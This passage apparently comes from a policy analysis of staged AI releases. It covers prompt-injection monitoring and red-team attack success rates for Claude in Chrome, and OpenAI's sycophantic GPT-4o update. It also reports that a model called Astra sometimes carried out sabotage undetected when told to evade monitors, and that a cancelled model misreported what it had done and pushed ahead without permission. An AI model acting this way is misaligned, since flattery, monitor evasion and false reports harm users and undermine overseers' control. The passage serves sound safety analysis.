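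### What to monitor

Prompt injection attacks are hard for users to notice, so Anthropic can't depend on users to report them. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes two automatic checks that its agent now has. One scans incoming content for hidden instructions, and the other examines each action before Claude takes it. A developer can learn from every attack such checks catch, including those that do no damage.

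OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for Astra. Programs check the model's reasoning and actions whenever an outside customer has it use tools. If they pause a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, they may prompt the user to review the action before it goes ahead. For developers who connect to the model through their own software, the task stops instead.

The monitors can miss things too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol did, so these results don't show that it is evading the monitors in ordinary use. But they do make a lack of alerts less reassuring.

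A developer can estimate how many failures its monitors miss by planting some itself. Suppose it stages 200 attacks against test accounts during the preview and the monitors catch 150, or 75%. If they also catch 30 real attacks, that would suggest about 40 took place. The true number could be higher, because planted attacks may be easier to spot than real ones.

Monitoring also has to cover the right harms. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company therefore could not easily tell how often its chatbot was harming people in a fragile state.

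### What should trigger a pause

A stopping rule should name the failure, the level at which the developer will stop the preview, and the person who can order the stop. In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT at the time. This case is a good test of such rules because OpenAI had a warning before the release.

Engineers had made many versions of the update and tried a handful on some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to use it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone disagreed. One member told the reporters that HH "felt off", and others described it as too eager to flatter people and keep them talking.

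OpenAI gave a milder account of the warning in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It wrote that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree) during hands-on testing. Three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss this problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, which would be a serious fault in the review.

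OpenAI released the model despite its testers' unease because the results with users were good. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, after loud complaints, it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an older version, which took about 24 hours.

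OpenAI reversed the release fairly quickly once it had decided to, in about two days. But HH had been available to everyone for most of four days, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. OpenAI had taken about a day to release HH to all its users and then watched the results for two days. If it had first released HH to 1% of users and watched for two days, it would have exposed at most about 5 million people.

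Even releasing HH in stages might not have helped if OpenAI had looked only at whether people liked the model, because they did. The metrics OpenAI relied on could have justified releasing it to more people at every stage. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* warns that testing updates this way can favour chatbots that keep users over ones that help them.

A rule that held releases when expert testers objected would have stopped this one before 24 April. The hold could last only until somebody had turned the worry into a test and run it. Some employee will feel uneasy about almost any update, so a permanent veto could keep a company from ever releasing anything. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could probably have made its own without much delay.

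OpenAI also needed a safe version to restore. It chose one from late March called GG, which it described as more balanced. But Altman wrote at the time that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. If OpenAI had gone back further, it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. A developer should therefore check its fallback version for sycophancy before a preview begins, and keep that version ready to run.

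An even earlier signal came in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails, but OpenAI still released the next update without testing it for sycophancy. A cluster of similar reports should be enough to pause new releases, even before anyone knows how common the problem is.

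Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if user tests looked good. It also planned to let people volunteer to try some updates early, which would clearly improve consent compared with an ordinary staged rollout.

The company appears to have applied the new rule in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was more capable than its predecessors but worse at being honest about what it had and hadn't done, and at asking permission before pushing ahead with a task. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) includes a quote that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI found these problems in internal testing, so no early users had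 to discover them.

OpenAI set that bar itself and also judged whether the model had met it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative welcomed the decision but argued that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. This matters most when stopping would hurt the business. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and a linked memo called for 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Someone with that target shouldn't decide whether to pause a release.

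An outside authority can also stop a release that should have continued. In June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, days after releasing them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. ABC News reported that Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risks that other public models didn't already pose. Whoever can stop a release should publish their reasons so that others can check them.

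### When to let more people in

In August 2025, Anthropic said that before making Claude for Chrome more widely available, it wanted to learn about more kinds of attack and get attackers' success rates "much closer to zero". This was a good aim but a weak rule, because it set no number and Anthropic could have declared it met at almost any point.

In November 2025, Anthropic opened the agent to everyone on the Max plan, and in December it extended the beta to its other paid plans. It announced the full release in August 2026 in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. The table shows the main test that Anthropic published with the pilot, the first expansion and the full release.

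| | August 2025 | November 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Pilot with 1,000 Max subscribers | Beta for all Max subscribers | General availability on all paid plans |
| Attacks used in the test | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | An automated attacker with 100 attempts in each environment | Stronger attacks from professional red teamers |
| Success rate for an earlier setup | 23.6% without the new safeguards | 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 with the original safeguards | 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 with November 2025 safeguards |
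| Success rate for the new setup | 11.2% | 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.3% for Claude Fable 5, none for Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 |

The figures in the last row fall from 11.2% to almost nothing, but they aren't directly comparable because Anthropic changed the attacks, the models, the safeguards and some of the settings between tests. For the 2026 results, it also changed how it judged whether an attack had succeeded. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of November 2025 had an attack success rate of 1.4% on that month's test and 16.7% on the harder one.

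Comparisons within a single test are more reliable. In November 2025, better safeguards alone cut the attack success rate for Sonnet 4 from 10.7% to 2.0%. On the 2026 test, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% of the time against Opus 5, both without added safeguards. So both the safeguards and the models improved, though nobody can say by what factor the agent became safer over the whole year.

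Anthropic also reported that no attacks succeeded against its newest models on its first evaluation, even without the added safeguards. It then rightly retired that evaluation, because a test on which every new model gets a perfect score can't show whether the next one is better. A perfect score also means less when the test is small. By the rule of three, no successful attacks in 123 attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2.4%.

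It is harder to tell what the pilot's users contributed. Anthropic trains Claude on a growing library of attacks from its own automated attackers, outside red teamers and monitoring of real use. Claude's results reflect all three sources, along with general improvements in the models. To isolate the effect of the attacks found in real use, Anthropic would have to train a version without them and see how much worse it did.

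The pilot probably supplied few of the attacks. If 1% of its 1,000 users encountered one each month, the total would have been about 30 in the three months before the first expansion. Gray Swan's later contest drew about 272,000 attack attempts. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that human security researchers consistently found more creative attacks than automated systems did.

The pilot was better suited to showing which sites people visited, what they asked Claude to do and how they used its permissions, all of which Anthropic had said it wanted to learn. A developer could learn the same things while blocking the riskiest actions. It could also record where it first saw each attack and publish the totals, so that other companies can judge whether a similar pilot is worth the risk.

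By the time of the general release, Anthropic had also given the agent more freedom. Claude can now approve its own actions if an automatic check finds them safe, and this is the default in the side panel that most subscribers use to give it tasks. The agent can also visit financial sites with the user's permission. The tests partly support these changes, but a developer learns more by changing one thing at a time. If it adds users and functions at the same time and attacks become more common, it won't know which change to reverse.

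Before each expansion, a developer should estimate how many people the larger release will harm, using its hardest current test and a realistic guess at how often users will meet an attack. It should expand only if it can find and help that many people, its monitors catch most planted failures, and it has practised switching the agent off. It should also consider how severe the remaining failures are. Anthropic checked the successful attacks against Fable 5 by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios, a finding that supports its decision more than the 0.3% figure does.

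Some users will still lose something. Anthropic's safety page says the risk "is not zero" and that users remain responsible for whatever Claude does in their browser, including purchases. If a million people used the agent, 1% encountered an attack each month and 0.3% of those attacks succeeded, there would be about 30 victims a month. Paying each of them $1,000 would cost $30,000 a month, which a company confident enough to release the agent to all its subscribers could easily afford.
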